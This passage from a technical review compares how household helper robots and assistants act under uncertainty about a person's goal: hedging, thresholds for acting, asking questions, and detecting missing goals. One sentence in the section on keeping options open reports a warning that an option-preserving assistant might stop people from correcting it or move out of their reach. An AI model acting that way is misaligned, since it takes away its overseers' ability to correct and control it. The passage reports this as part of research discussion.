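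Shah contrasts this with a robot that has two separate parts, one that estimates what Alice wants and one that acts on the estimate. The part that acts can't include a question in its plan, because only the other part asks questions. When one system does both, its plan can depend on an answer it hasn't received yet. Such a robot can also learn by watching. In another of Shah's examples, it first puts dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is useful whatever comes next. It then sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie and gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater.

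These are arguments about what an ideal robot would do. Shah says in the interview that the paper is about mathematically optimal agents and does not cover how to build them.

As a made-up example, suppose the crust takes 30 steps, a filling takes 10, and Alice gets home after 40. If the robot makes only the crust and then waits for her answer, the pie is ready 10 steps after she gives it. If the robot guesses a filling, there is a one-in-three chance that the pie is ready at once, but otherwise the robot has to start over and needs another 40 steps, so the average wait is about 27 steps. Guessing shortens the average wait only when one filling has a probability above 0.75.

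NOPA's score would lead the robot to make the crust, but not to wait for Alice before starting on a filling. Each filling has a probability of one third. If adding one takes 20 steps and lies beyond the predicted plans, it scores 80 ÷ 3 − 20 − 5, or about 1.7. This is above zero, so the robot would start on one of the fillings before Alice arrived. The formula has no term for what the robot is likely to learn later, or for how hard it is to remove apples from a crust.

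### Keeping options open until the goal is known

The pie example has a mathematical counterpart in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022), which studies what an assistant should do when it will be told the goal later. The paper models this as a delayed-specification assistance game. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share a reward function, which assigns a value to each state of the world, but only the person knows it at the start. In the delayed version, the person reveals the whole function at a random time *t*. Until then the assistant learns nothing about it, and nothing the assistant does affects when the person reveals it.

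Once it knows the goal, the assistant should simply pursue it as well as possible. The hard part is what to do beforehand. Turner and colleagues prove that the value of any way of behaving splits into two parts:

value = (1 − γ) · E[Σ γⁱ · R̄(*s*ᵢ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ · POWER(*s*ₜ)]

Here γ is the discount factor, the sum runs over the steps up to time *t*, and R̄(*s*) is the reward of state *s* averaged over all the possible goals. The first part is the reward the assistant can expect before it knows the goal. POWER(*s*) measures how well the assistant could do from state *s* onward if it knew the goal, averaged over the possible goals. The second part is therefore the value of being in a good position when the assistant learns the goal.

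In the pie example, nobody eats before Alice gets home, so the first part is the same whatever the robot does, and only how well placed it is when she arrives matters. A finished crust is better than an apple pie because it is close to all three pies instead of one. If the robot will never learn the goal, the second part disappears, and the best it can do is maximise the average reward.

Turner and colleagues give two everyday examples. An Uber driver without a passenger can wait close to many likely customers. A restaurant that doesn't know what its next guests will order can prepare for a range of dishes.

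The problem becomes much easier to solve if the chance of learning the goal is the same at every step. Write *h* for that chance. The assistant can then treat the situation as an ordinary planning problem with no hidden information, using a new reward:

R′(*s*) = (1 − *h*) · E[R(*s*)] + *h* · E[V*(*s*)]

V*(*s*) is the best total reward the assistant could get from state *s* if it knew the goal, and the averages run over the possible goals. The planner also multiplies the discount factor by 1 − *h*. As *h* approaches 1, the assistant moves to whichever state has the highest average V*, as QMDP does. QMDP is in effect the special case in which the assistant always learns the goal after its next action. When *h* is small, the assistant gives more weight to the reward it can collect before learning the goal.

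In a home, unlike in this game, the person is working rather than just waiting to make an announcement, and the evidence arrives gradually. POWER also measures the assistant's options, not the person's. Turner and colleagues warn that an assistant working around people might protect its options by preventing them from correcting it, or wander so far off that they can no longer easily reach it. A milder household example would be a robot that keeps holding the plates because it can then take them to any table, while the person looks for them in the cabinet.

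The same work suggests a better measure of disturbance than counting displaced objects. Turner and colleagues connect their game to AUP, an earlier method that penalises an action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. In one of their grid worlds, an agent on its way to a target can push a crate into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. Counting displaced objects would penalise this as much as moving a fork to the table. AUP can distinguish the two actions because pushing the crate into the corner rules out every goal that needs it elsewhere.

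### Helping only where the person is stuck

Saving time isn't always what a person wants from a helper. *Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that people who are old, ill or disabled may feel diminished when a robot takes over things they can do themselves. Its challenge, built in AI2-THOR, another household simulator, uses six numbers to describe the simulated person's limited abilities: how high they can reach, how much they can lift, and how well they can open, close, switch on and switch off things. The helper sees neither the numbers nor the person's goal. It should find the step the person can't manage, which the paper calls the bottleneck, and help only with that.

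In one of their examples, the person wants to put a potato in the microwave but can't open the door. The ideal helper opens it and leaves the rest to the person. NOPA would have no reason to single out the door, because its predictions come from a planner that can do everything the chore requires. It would predict that the person will open the microwave in a step or two, and so estimate that helping saves little time. It might well fetch the next potato instead, which the person could have done alone.

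Cao and colleagues trained their helper by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The helper earns 20 points for completing one of the person's goals but loses 30 if the person could have done it alone, for a net loss of 10. If the person can manage alone with probability *c*, completing the goal brings an expected 20 − 30*c* points. Helping is therefore worthwhile when *c* is below two thirds, ignoring a small penalty per step and a penalty of 20 for an unfinished task. Unlike NOPA's break-even point, which depends on distances, this one depends only on what the person is able to do.

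The penalty works only if it comes late enough in training. When the penalty applied from the start, the helper completed 18% of the test tasks, presumably because it learned to avoid helping before it had learned how to help. Cao and colleagues therefore trained the helper without the penalty for the first 840 rounds and with it for the last 240, and this helper completed 48%.

In Smart Help, one neural network takes in observations of the person over a short window of recent steps and produces two lists of numbers, one about the current goal and one about the person's abilities. A second network uses these lists and the present scene to choose an action. During training, classifiers read the goal and the abilities from the lists, but Cao and colleagues removed them before training the second network, so it never receives an explicit probability for each goal or the name of a single goal.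 The equation that motivates the design averages over every combination of goal and ability, weighted by its probability, but the trained system doesn't compute that average. The lists may still carry some information about how uncertain the first network is, but nothing in the design guarantees that the second one uses it to hedge.

The "goal" here is also smaller than in NOPA. It is the subtask the person is working on now, such as putting a cup in a cabinet, and it changes every few steps. The system doesn't keep a list of whole chores the person might be doing.

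The tests covered 14 combinations of task and ability in ten unfamiliar rooms, with a limit of 30 steps.

| Helper | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Tree search, told the true goal | 59% |
| Smart Help, trained without the penalty | 49% |
| Smart Help, full version | 48% |
| Language model (GPT-3.5) | 35% |
| Tree search with one predicted goal | 18% |
| Tree search with a random goal | 4% |

The gap between 59% and 18% among the tree-search helpers shows how much a helper that commits to one predicted goal depends on that prediction being correct. Smart Help did far better with the same goal-inference network, but it also learned its policy from many practice episodes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from not committing to a single guess.

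Adding the penalty late in training barely changed the completion rate and raised the score for giving only necessary help from 0.455 to 0.498. Cao and colleagues define this score as the share of the helper's completed goals that the person needed help with, counting failed tasks as zero. It therefore can't be higher than the completion rate, but the published score is 0.498 and the completion rate is 0.483. Either the definition or the calculation must differ from the paper's description, so the score needs some caution.

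Cao and colleagues also left out seven combinations in which the person could finish the task alone. The person needed some help in every remaining test, so the results don't show whether the helper would avoid interfering with someone who needed no help.

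## Waiting for more evidence, or asking

If a helper finds no subtask that is useful under enough of the possible goals, it can still wait or ask. Waiting leads to fewer wrong moves, because the person's next actions usually rule out some goals, but the helper loses time when it could have been working alongside the person. *Robots That Take Initiative* points out that when there are many possible goals, a helper that waits until it is confident in one of them may have no time left to act.

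The earlier example with the plate on the shelf shows how the two effects compare. A correct delivery saves the person 10 steps and a wrong one costs 8. If the likelier of two tables has probability *p*, delivering now saves 10*p* − 8(1 − *p*) = 18*p* − 8 steps on average. If the helper waits until the person shows which table it is, the delivery is certain to save 10 steps, unless the person has already fetched the plate. Write *q* for the probability that the person gets there first. Waiting then saves 10(1 − *q*) steps on average, which is better than delivering now when

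*q* < 1.8(1 − *p*)

When the tables are equally likely, the helper should wait unless the person has at least a 90% chance of fetching the plate first. This threshold falls to 45% at *p* = 0.75 and 18% at *p* = 0.9. The calculation slightly overstates the benefit of waiting because it assumes that the correct table always becomes clear and that a late delivery doesn't delay the helper's other errands.

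### A threshold for acting

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived a simpler rule that doesn't require predicting what the person will do next. The rule was for LookOut, a scheduling assistant that Microsoft Research added to the company's email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, and then had to decide whether to open the calendar without being asked.

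The decision has four possible outcomes, each with a utility, a number that says how good the outcome is for the person.

| | The person has the goal | The person doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| The helper acts | *u*(act, goal) | *u*(act, no goal) |
| The helper holds back | *u*(hold, goal) | *u*(hold, no goal) |

If *p* is the probability that the person has the goal, the expected utilities are

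act: *p* · *u*(act, goal) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(act, no goal)
hold: *p* · *u*(hold, goal) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(hold, no goal)

Write *B* for the benefit of wanted help, *u*(act, goal) − *u*(hold, goal), and *C* for the cost of unwanted help, *u*(hold, no goal) − *u*(act, no goal). Acting is better when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, so the threshold is

*p*\* = *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *B*. With the plate on the shelf, *B* is 10 and *C* is 8, so the threshold is 0.44. A guess between two equally likely tables was therefore slightly better than doing nothing, and a guess among three was worse. If a mistake loses nine times as much as a correct action gains, the helper needs to be 90% sure.

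The threshold also depends on circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers it. In the shelf example, a spare plate would reduce *C* to zero, because the person could take that one. The threshold would then be zero too, apart from any penalty for the helper's own effort. NOPA's option of doing nothing also works as a threshold, but NOPA's score has no term for *C*.

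In this calculation, holding back means never helping. Horvitz treated the timing of help separately. He recorded how long users spent on a message before they scheduled anything, and found that the time rose with message length along an S-shaped curve. LookOut could then delay its offer until the user had probably finished reading. A household helper can't separate whether to help from when to help as easily, because the person's actions during the delay also change *p*.

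### Where a question fits

LookOut could also ask whether the user wanted its help. An unnecessary question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but if the user does want the action, asking first is slightly worse than just doing it. Asking is therefore best when the probability that the user wants help is in the middle range, above one threshold for asking and below a higher one for acting.

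Suppose the helper at the shelf can ask, "Shall I take this plate to the kitchen table?", and answering takes the person *k* steps. If the answer is yes, the person saves 10 − *k* steps. If it is no, the helper leaves the plate alone and the person loses *k* steps. Asking therefore saves 10*p* − *k* steps on average. Asking is better than holding back when *p* is above *k*/10, and better than acting when *p* is below 1 − *k*/8.

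| Cost of the question | Hold back | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.875 | Above 0.875 |
| 2 steps | Below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.75 | Above 0.75 |
| 4 steps | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.50 | Above 0.50 |
| 5 steps | Below 0.44 | Never | Above 0.44 |

The middle band, where asking is best, disappears when a question takes about 4.4 steps. If asking takes longer than that, the helper should either act or leave the plate where it is.

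"Which table is it for?" is a better question, because either answer lets the helper deliver the plate correctly. If asking takes *k* steps, it saves 10 − *k* steps whatever the answer, and is better than guessing the likelier table whenever *p* is below 1 − *k*/18. If it takes one step, asking is better than guessing when the helper is less than 94% sure, and better than waiting when the person has more than a 10% chance of fetching the plate first. A QMDP helper would never ask, because it gives no value to information.

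Horvitz also tried to make questions and wrong guesses less disruptive. If the user ignored a question, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, after a delay that depended on how likely the user was to want help. If it couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Opening a cabinet without taking anything out is similar partial help in a home. Users could set LookOut's thresholds themselves, and Horvitz gives no measurements of whether they made users better off.

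### Waiting and then committing

Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, compared a helper that keeps hedging with two that gather evidence before committing to a goal. One commits after a fixed number of the person's actions, the other once its belief in a goal passes a threshold. Shen and colleagues adapted the first from a 2018 method by Pozanco and colleagues, in which an agent predicts an opponent's goal in order to block it.

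The threshold helper follows *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* (Shvo, Hari and colleagues, 2022), which used Pepper, a semi-humanoid robot. In the paper's kitchen example, Alice puts a bowl in one cabinet and leaves the room. Bob then moves it to another cabinet. When Alice comes back and takes a can of soup, Pepper infers that she wants to make soup and will look for the bowl in the wrong place. It can tell her where the bowl is or put it back where she left it. Either action addresses the kind of false belief that made the person walk back for a missing apple in Watch-And-Help.

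Pepper needs much less confidence to tell Alice about the bowl than to move it. Pepper's sentence begins "If you're looking for", so if Alice wanted coffee instead, she would only hear a few unnecessary words. Moving the bowl when she didn't need it could cause trouble for Bob, who expects to find it where he put it.

### Keys, doors and up to six goals

Shen and colleagues tested their helpers in a grid of 9, 16 or 25 rooms around a hallway. Coloured doors block the rooms, and the matching keys are scattered about. The simulated person has to reach a certain spot in one of the rooms, which usually means first finding the right key and opening the door. The helper sees everything except which of two to six possible spots is the goal. It can pick up keys and open doors, and unlike the person, it can walk through walls.

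In one example, the person would need 17 steps to reach the red goal without help. The helper sees the person move toward the blue key and raises its probability that the person wants the red goal from 0.5 to about 0.8. It then fetches the key and opens the blue door. The person plans a shorter route and arrives after 11 steps.

#### Updating the belief through subtasks

In this study, a subtask is a change to one part of the environment, such as picking up the blue key or unlocking the red door. For each possible goal, the helper finds the shortest sequence of subtasks that achieves it. It then estimates which subtask the person is heading for and how well that subtask fits each goal.

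To judge the next subtask, the helper compares the cost implied by the person's movements with the lowest possible cost. If Δ*d*(*c*) is the extra cost for subtask *c*, the likelihood is

L(*c*) = exp(−Δ*d*(*c*)) ÷ Σ exp(−Δ*d*(*k*))

where the sum runs over all the possible next subtasks *k*. Suppose these are fetching the blue key and fetching the red key, which start out equally likely. The person takes one step toward the blue key and away from the red one. If costs count the steps taken so far plus those still to go, the step adds nothing to the blue trip but two steps to the red trip, one to go the wrong way and one to come back. The ratio of the likelihoods is then 1 to *e*⁻², or 0.135, and the probability of the blue key rises to 0.88.

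The helper then links subtasks to goals by counting how many subtasks would remain after each one. A subtask that leaves the person no closer to a goal than before counts against that goal. The final belief averages over the possible next subtasks:

P(*g* | *s*) = Σ P(*g* | *c*) · P(*c* | *s*)

Whenever somebody picks up a key or opens a door, the person's best route may change. The helper then recalculates the subtask sequences, using its current belief as the new prior. Unlike NOPA, this method accounts for changes the helper itself makes and carries earlier evidence forward.

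However, the helper doesn't carry forward everything it has learned. To get starting probabilities for the next subtasks, it finds the weights that best reproduce its belief about the goals, then exponentiates them and rescales them to sum to 1. This turns weights of 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so the helper may start each new stage less sure of the next subtask than its evidence justifies.

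#### Choosing by expected payoff

For each subtask it could do now, the helper calculates how many steps the person would save under each goal if that subtask were already complete, and averages over its belief:

payoff(*c*) = Σ P(*g* | *s*) · (cost for *g* now − cost for *g* once *c* is done)

In the example, opening the blue door saves the person 6 steps if they want the red goal. If opening the red door would save 4 steps under the other goal, the helper should choose the blue door when the probability of the red goal is above 0.4. Picking up a key saves no steps by itself, so the rule gives it the saving from the first later subtask that helps, such as opening the matching door.

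The payoff leaves out the time the helper needs. A door that saves 6 steps gets the same score whether its key is 2 or 30 steps away, even if the person would have opened the door long before the helper arrived. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest including the helper's own effort in future work.

The payoff also leaves out harm. If completing a subtask would make the person's route longer, the rule either credits it with a later saving or drops it, so no subtask gets a negative score. In Horvitz's terms, *C* and the threshold are both zero, so the helper acts whenever some subtask would help under some goal.

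Before they commit, the fixed-wait and threshold helpers use the same payoff rule and treat all goals as equally likely, so they are already fetching keys while they gather evidence. None of the helpers stands still to watch the person, so the experiment compares ways of using the evidence but doesn't measure how much idle waiting would hurt performance.

### What the five helpers saved

Shen and colleagues compared five helpers by counting the steps each saved the person. Their own method is continuous hedging. Hedging without inference uses the same payoff rule but always treats the goals as equally likely. The nearest-key helper takes the closest key to the closest door.

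| Helper | 2 goals | 3 goals | 4 goals | 5 goals | 6 goals | All | Share of cases with a saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous hedging | 14.42 | 9.89 | 17.01 | 15.88 | 11.57 | 13.71 | 65% |
| Threshold commitment | 14.53 | 8.73 | 13.84 | 12.75 | 10.53 | 12.03 | 62% |
| Hedging without inference | 13.29 | 6.34 | 12.06 | 11.06 | 8.20 | 10.14 | 45% |
| Commitment after six actions | 11.44 | 6.84 | 13.78 | 9.81 | 8.08 | 9.93 | 58% |
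| Nearest key | 1.86 | 2.22 | 5.21 | 5.63 | 5.90 | 4.13 | 40% |

The person needed an average of 54.55 steps alone and 40.84 with continuous hedging, a speedup of about 0.34, but in 35% of cases this helper saved no steps or made the journey longer. Shen and colleagues describe the test set as 500 instances, 100 for each number of goals, but their percentages fit 507 instances in slightly unequal groups, a difference too small to affect the results.

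Hedging without inference did about as well on average as watching six actions and then committing. It saved steps in 45% of cases, compared with 58% for watching first, so it must have saved more when it helped or lost less when it didn't. Choosing subtasks well saved more steps than inferring the goal. Replacing the nearest-key rule with the payoff rule saved 6.01 more steps, and adding inference to the payoff rule saved another 3.57.

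With two goals, the threshold helper did slightly better than continuous hedging, saving 0.11 more steps and helping in 77% of cases, compared with 70% for hedging. Shen and colleagues suggest that committing early reduces the search when there are few goals. Continuous hedging led with three or more goals, which they take as a sign that it works better as the goal becomes more ambiguous. But its lead rose from 1.16 steps with three goals to about 3.1 with four or five, then fell to 1.04 with six.

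They also report statistically significant differences between the methods in an analysis of variance. This only tests whether the methods differ at all, and the nearest-key helper alone might account for the result. It doesn't establish that continuous hedging is better than threshold commitment, which is the closer and more interesting comparison.

### How strong a test of commitment this was

The threshold helper needed very little evidence to commit to a goal. Shen and colleagues set its threshold 0.05 above the probability each goal would have if all were equally likely, which gives 0.55 with two goals, 0.30 with four and 0.22 with six. If its probabilities were accurate, a helper that committed at 0.22 would be wrong 78% of the time.

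A threshold should depend on how much right help gains and wrong help loses, and these amounts don't change in a regular way with the number of goals. If the alternative were to do nothing, Horvitz's formula would justify a threshold of 0.22 when a wrong action loses about 0.28 times what a right one gains, and a threshold of 0.55 when it loses 1.2 times the gain. Shen and colleagues' main results don't include a stricter threshold, such as 0.8, so they don't show how a helper that waited for more evidence would have done. Those results also cover only one fixed wait, of six actions.

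Neither committing helper could switch goals once it had committed. In one layout, the way to the red goal leads past the green goal, so the threshold helper assigns green a higher probability, commits to it, and helps toward green for the rest of the episode, even after the person has walked past it. A helper that acted only on the most likely goal but updated that choice at every step could have recovered, but the comparison doesn't include one. The advantage of continuous hedging could therefore come partly from averaging over goals and partly from being able to revise.

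#### When the person makes random moves

In another test, the person took a random legal action with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 at each step. The helpers still assumed that the person planned well. The table shows how many steps the person needed, so lower numbers are better.

| Chance of a random action | No help | Continuous hedging | Hedging without inference | Threshold commitment | Commitment after six actions | Nearest key |
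|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.55 | 40.84 | 44.41 | 42.52 | 44.62 | 50.42 |
| 0.1 | 63.59 | 47.29 | 49.65 | 51.34 | 53.23 | 56.56 |
| 0.2 | 75.25 | 50.55 | 51.75 | 59.62 | 59.62 | 64.34 |
| 0.3 | 90.58 | 57.69 | 60.09 | 69.32 | 70.12 | 73.85 |
| 0.4 | 112.52 | 65.35 | 69.11 | 64.11 | 84.29 | 103.40 |
| 0.5 | 143.84 | 76.18 | 78.26 | 87.07 | 93.06 | 104.83 |

Shen and colleagues write that their method did best at every noise level and that both committing helpers did worse than hedging without inference once there was noise. Their figures contradict both claims at a noise level of 0.4, where the threshold helper needed 64.11 steps and continuous hedging needed 65.35. The 64.11 figure looks odd, however, because the threshold helper needed more steps at a noise level of 0.3, when the person was easier to predict. It may be a misprint or a chance result.

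At the other noise levels, a helper that learned nothing about the goal did better than both helpers that learned something and then committed. A random step can look like evidence for the wrong goal, and a helper that can't revise its choice can't correct the mistake. Inference still helped when the helper didn't commit, but only by 1 to 4 steps. These results are the study's best evidence against early commitment, since real people are also less predictable than a planner.

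The results may transfer only partly to household chores. An open door stays useful to anyone who needs to pass through it, whereas a plate on the wrong table creates work. A helper with the wrong goal can still get in the way in the door task by carrying off a key, but it can't undo a finished placement. The helper can also walk through walls and so reach keys long before the person could, which makes early help more valuable than it would be in an apartment.

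### Speaking when it would change a plan

A helper that can talk must decide when a question or remark is worth the interruption. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024) proposed in *GOMA* that a helper speak only when the information would change what somebody is about to do. They tested the method in VirtualHome. Each agent saw only part of the apartment, so each might know where to find something the other needed.

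GOMA considers two kinds of message, telling the person where an object is and asking the person where one is. It scores them by how far they would change the plans:

value of telling = KL(person's plan after hearing it ‖ person's plan before) − *C*
value of asking = KL(helper's plan after the answer ‖ helper's plan before) − *C*

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of action probabilities, and *C* is now the penalty for speaking. Silence has a value of zero, so at each step the helper picks the message with the highest value, or says nothing if every message has a negative value.

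Suppose the person needs plates and will look in the fridge with probability 0.8 and on the coffee table with probability 0.2. The plates are on the coffee table, and once told, the person would go there with probability 0.9. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 1.15

so the helper speaks if *C* is below 1.15. Telling a person who is setting the table that there is an apple in the cabinet would change nothing, so that message has a value of −*C*.

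Ying and colleagues use the divergence as a stand-in for a message's effect on the whole task, which is hard to estimate directly. The divergence doesn't measure time saved, so a hint about which of two neighbouring cabinets to open can score as highly as a hint that saves a walk across the apartment.

The experiment used 25 simulated scenarios in five apartments, each run three times. The person began by asking for help with part of the goal, and the helper used a language model to infer the rest. With GOMA, the chore took an average of 20.08 steps, a speedup of 0.56 over the person working alone. This was significantly better than the results with the other helpers, including one that never spoke.

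A helper that mentioned random objects spoke an average of 5.41 times per chore and did only slightly better than the silent one. CoELA, a helper built on a language model, spoke 3.03 times, but only about its own progress. For instance, after the person asked it to find a fork, it would say that it had found one but not mention the objects the person was looking for.

A helper that talks too much can do worse than a silent one. Ying and colleagues also tested GOMA in Overcooked, a cooking game. They scored each helper with a total, where lower is better, that counted each message as one step and included a penalty for food that went cold. A helper that reported every finished subgoal and regularly asked about the person's progress averaged 72.0, against 65.05 for a silent helper and 58.06 for GOMA.

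Twelve people then completed 60 trials with the VirtualHome helpers. GOMA again gave the largest speedup, and participants rated it best at helping, understanding their goal, sending useful messages and avoiding unnecessary ones. The helper that mentioned random objects now did no better than the silent one, because people stopped paying attention to it. Although CoELA inferred the goal in the same way as GOMA, participants felt that only GOMA understood it, apparently because its remarks were relevant. Twelve trials per helper are too few to estimate the size of these differences with much precision.

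GOMA's questions are about where things are, so the study doesn't show what a helper gains by asking which goal the person has. It also doesn't report the benefits of asking and telling separately. But the same test could apply to a question about the goal. While every possible goal calls for plates, knowing which table they're for wouldn't change the helper's next action, so it could fetch them without asking. Asking becomes worthwhile when the routes to the tables separate.

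### Home robots that step in unprompted

When unsure, some recent robots consult another program instead of the person. *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning* (Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub, 2026) describes GLOBE, a system that predicts which object somebody will need next from the order in which that person usually does things. If the best prediction has a probability below 0.5, GLOBE gives a short list of candidates to a language model, which picks one.

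On records of household routines without added disturbances, this raised the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0.72 to 0.73, but the test predictions took 192.49 seconds instead of 0.86. A language model may supply the general fact that breakfast often involves a cup, but not the fact that this person wants the coffee table set today. Gonzalez and colleagues also report only how accurate the predictions were, and wrong predictions about a recording make no work for anyone.

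*Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova) measures that work in VirtualHome. The robot, GAP, learns the routines of a simulated household over several weeks and moves objects without being asked. A language model plays the person and reacts to each unexpected move by leaving the object where the robot put it, putting it back, or taking it to where it will be needed next.

They report two measures of the robot's effect, both as percentages of the moves the person would make alone. Net actions saved are the moves the person could skip minus the extra moves made to undo the robot's work. Perturbed actions are moves the person still had to make, but from an unexpected place, such as fetching a bowl from the wrong shelf. They also use a scripted person, who follows the usual routine and never makes a separate move to undo anything.

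| Helper | Net saved, reacting person | Perturbed, reacting person | Net saved, scripted person | Perturbed, scripted person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 10.1% |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% | 48.3% |
| Language model alone | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| Oracle | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% | 8.8% |

SLaTe-PRO and STREAK are earlier systems that predict object movements from habits. When the person reacted, STREAK perturbed the fewest actions of any helper except the oracle, but it created far more work than it saved. It appeared useful with the scripted person, so a test that doesn't let the person undo anything can make a harmful robot look helpful. The reacting person is a language model, so these figures still need checking with real households.

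GAP considers a move only if its confidence is above 0.1, the setting that saved the most actions in Patel and Chernova's tests. By Horvitz's formula, a threshold this low would make sense if a wrong move wasted a ninth as many actions as a right one saved. If the person undid every wrong move with one action of their own, the threshold should be 0.5. The lower threshold works partly because the simulated person often leaves harmless mistakes alone or corrects them during a trip they had to make anyway.

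After a move passes the confidence limit, GAP also checks whether it comes too early in the chore and whether the person has accepted similar moves before. With the scripted person, 80% of GAP's moves toward a current goal were correct, as were 64% of its moves to prepare for a goal the person had not yet started. With the reacting person, the figures were 62% and 53%.

GAP also learns how long to wait. It initially makes a move no more than 30 minutes before it expects the person to need it. Each success lengthens this window by about 1.7 minutes, and each reversal by the person shortens it by about 3.3 minutes. These changes balance when the person reverses one move in three. That rate may be acceptable if every action counts equally, as Patel and Chernova assume, but somebody who had to put back every third object the robot moved might well switch it off.

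## When the true goal is not among the guesses

Hedging protects a helper that might pick the wrong goal from its list, but it doesn't help when the true goal is missing from the list, because the helper then scores every action by how well it serves goals the person doesn't have. More evidence can make this worse, because Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities of the listed goals to add up to one, so the goal that fits the evidence least badly can end up looking almost certain.

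Suppose a person is packing a picnic basket in the hallway. The helper considers only three goals, all equally likely at first: setting the kitchen table, setting the coffee table and loading the dishwasher. The hallway lies roughly in the direction of the kitchen table, so each of the person's next four actions has a likelihood of 0.3 under the kitchen-table goal and 0.1 under each of the other two.

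| Actions seen | Kitchen table | Coffee table | Dishwasher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If someone packing a basket would take each action with probability 0.9, the four actions are 81 times more likely under the picnic goal than under the kitchen goal. If the helper had given the picnic a starting probability of 0.01, that probability would now be about 0.71. But a goal that isn't on the list starts at zero, and multiplying by any likelihood leaves it there. In the CLIPS problem with the wrong belief, the true goal still had a small probability, so later evidence could have raised it.

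A helper that averages over these goals will now confidently take plates to the kitchen table. It might have done better at the start, when it considered the goals equally likely and so favoured fetching plates without choosing a destination. A picnic needs plates too, so hedging can help with a missing goal by luck if that goal resembles the listed ones. NOPA's resampling doesn't solve the problem, because every new batch of guesses comes from a network trained on the same five chores.

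### Noticing that nothing fits

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out that methods like these choose among hypotheses without checking whether any of them is correct. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her body. The robot keeps track of its distance from the table but not from people. The push also changes the arm's height, so the robot wrongly learns to move closer to the table.

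Their remedy is to check whether the push was a sensible way to bring about the change the robot noticed. The robot estimates

β = *k* ÷ [2(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*\*‖²)]

where *u* is the push, *u*\* is the gentlest push that would have produced the same change, and *k* is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. Somebody who wanted the arm lower would press straight down, which makes the two efforts nearly equal and β large. A mostly sideways push wastes effort and gives a small β, so the robot learns little from it. Twelve people corrected an arm that was carrying a cup, and β was significantly higher when the robot kept track of the feature they meant to correct.

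A household helper could make the same check by comparing the person's route with the shortest one for each listed goal. If the route is wasteful for every goal, the list may be incomplete, or the person may just be wandering. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) acknowledges that this kind of check can't distinguish a missing goal from a poor model of how people act. A wrong hypothesis may also explain the evidence well enough that the robot mistakes the missing goal for slight noise.

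The picnic example has this problem, since the person looks like somebody setting the kitchen table rather carelessly. Adding a catch-all goal called "something else" might not help. If its probability starts at 0.1 and it gives every action a likelihood of 0.2, its probability falls to 0.06 after the four actions, because the kitchen goal still fits them better. The helper needs a specific alternative that fits the actions better than the kitchen goal does.

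### Proposing new goals along the way

The word-spelling method in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* proposes more goals after every action and scores each new one against everything the agent has done so far, so a word proposed late can still score as well as one proposed early. The method also drops "pink" if the agent puts *t* on top of *p*, because that move would make no sense for somebody spelling "pink". It was about as accurate as checking every possible word and took much less computation. But the proposals come from a dictionary, which offers 145 to 807 words per puzzle, and there is no such dictionary of household goals.

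Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use a language model instead. Their robot arm helps a person who is steering it with a joystick, and each particle is a short goal such as Open(Oven). The language model receives a written description of the scene, along with the goals that the person has completed or the robot has rejected. Many parallel calls each propose goals, and the robot groups those that mean the same thing. It keeps processing proposals until an estimate of coverage reaches 0.95:

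coverage = 1 − (number of goals proposed only once ÷ number of proposals)

After 40 proposals, for instance, the robot can stop if only two goals have come up exactly once. It drops those two and gives each of the others a starting weight equal to its share of the remaining 38 proposals. Once the person has opened the oven, fewer goals make sense, so the set shrinks.

Coverage measures how likely the language model is to repeat a goal it has already proposed, so high coverage doesn't mean the list contains the person's goal. A model that always proposes the same three wrong goals reaches full coverage almost immediately. Dropping goals that appear only once also removes unusual ones, and the person may want one of those.

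#### Weighting the goals and leaving the person in control

For each goal, the robot works out how it would move the arm and compares that motion with the joystick input, averaged over one second. The likelihood is

P(input | goal) ∝ exp[β · (sim + 1)]

β sets how fast the weights change, and sim is the cosine of the angle between the two motions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. With β at 1, each update multiplies the odds of a goal straight ahead by about 2.7 relative to one directly to the side. No goal's weight can exceed 0.95.

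If sim is below zero for every goal, the robot gives no help, and the language model takes the failure into account in its next proposals. This directly tests whether the true goal is missing from the list, but the test is lenient. If five goals lie in unrelated directions, a push in a random direction has only a 1 in 32 chance of pointing away from all five. The longer the list, the more often some wrong goal will seem to fit.

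The arm's actual motion is a blend:

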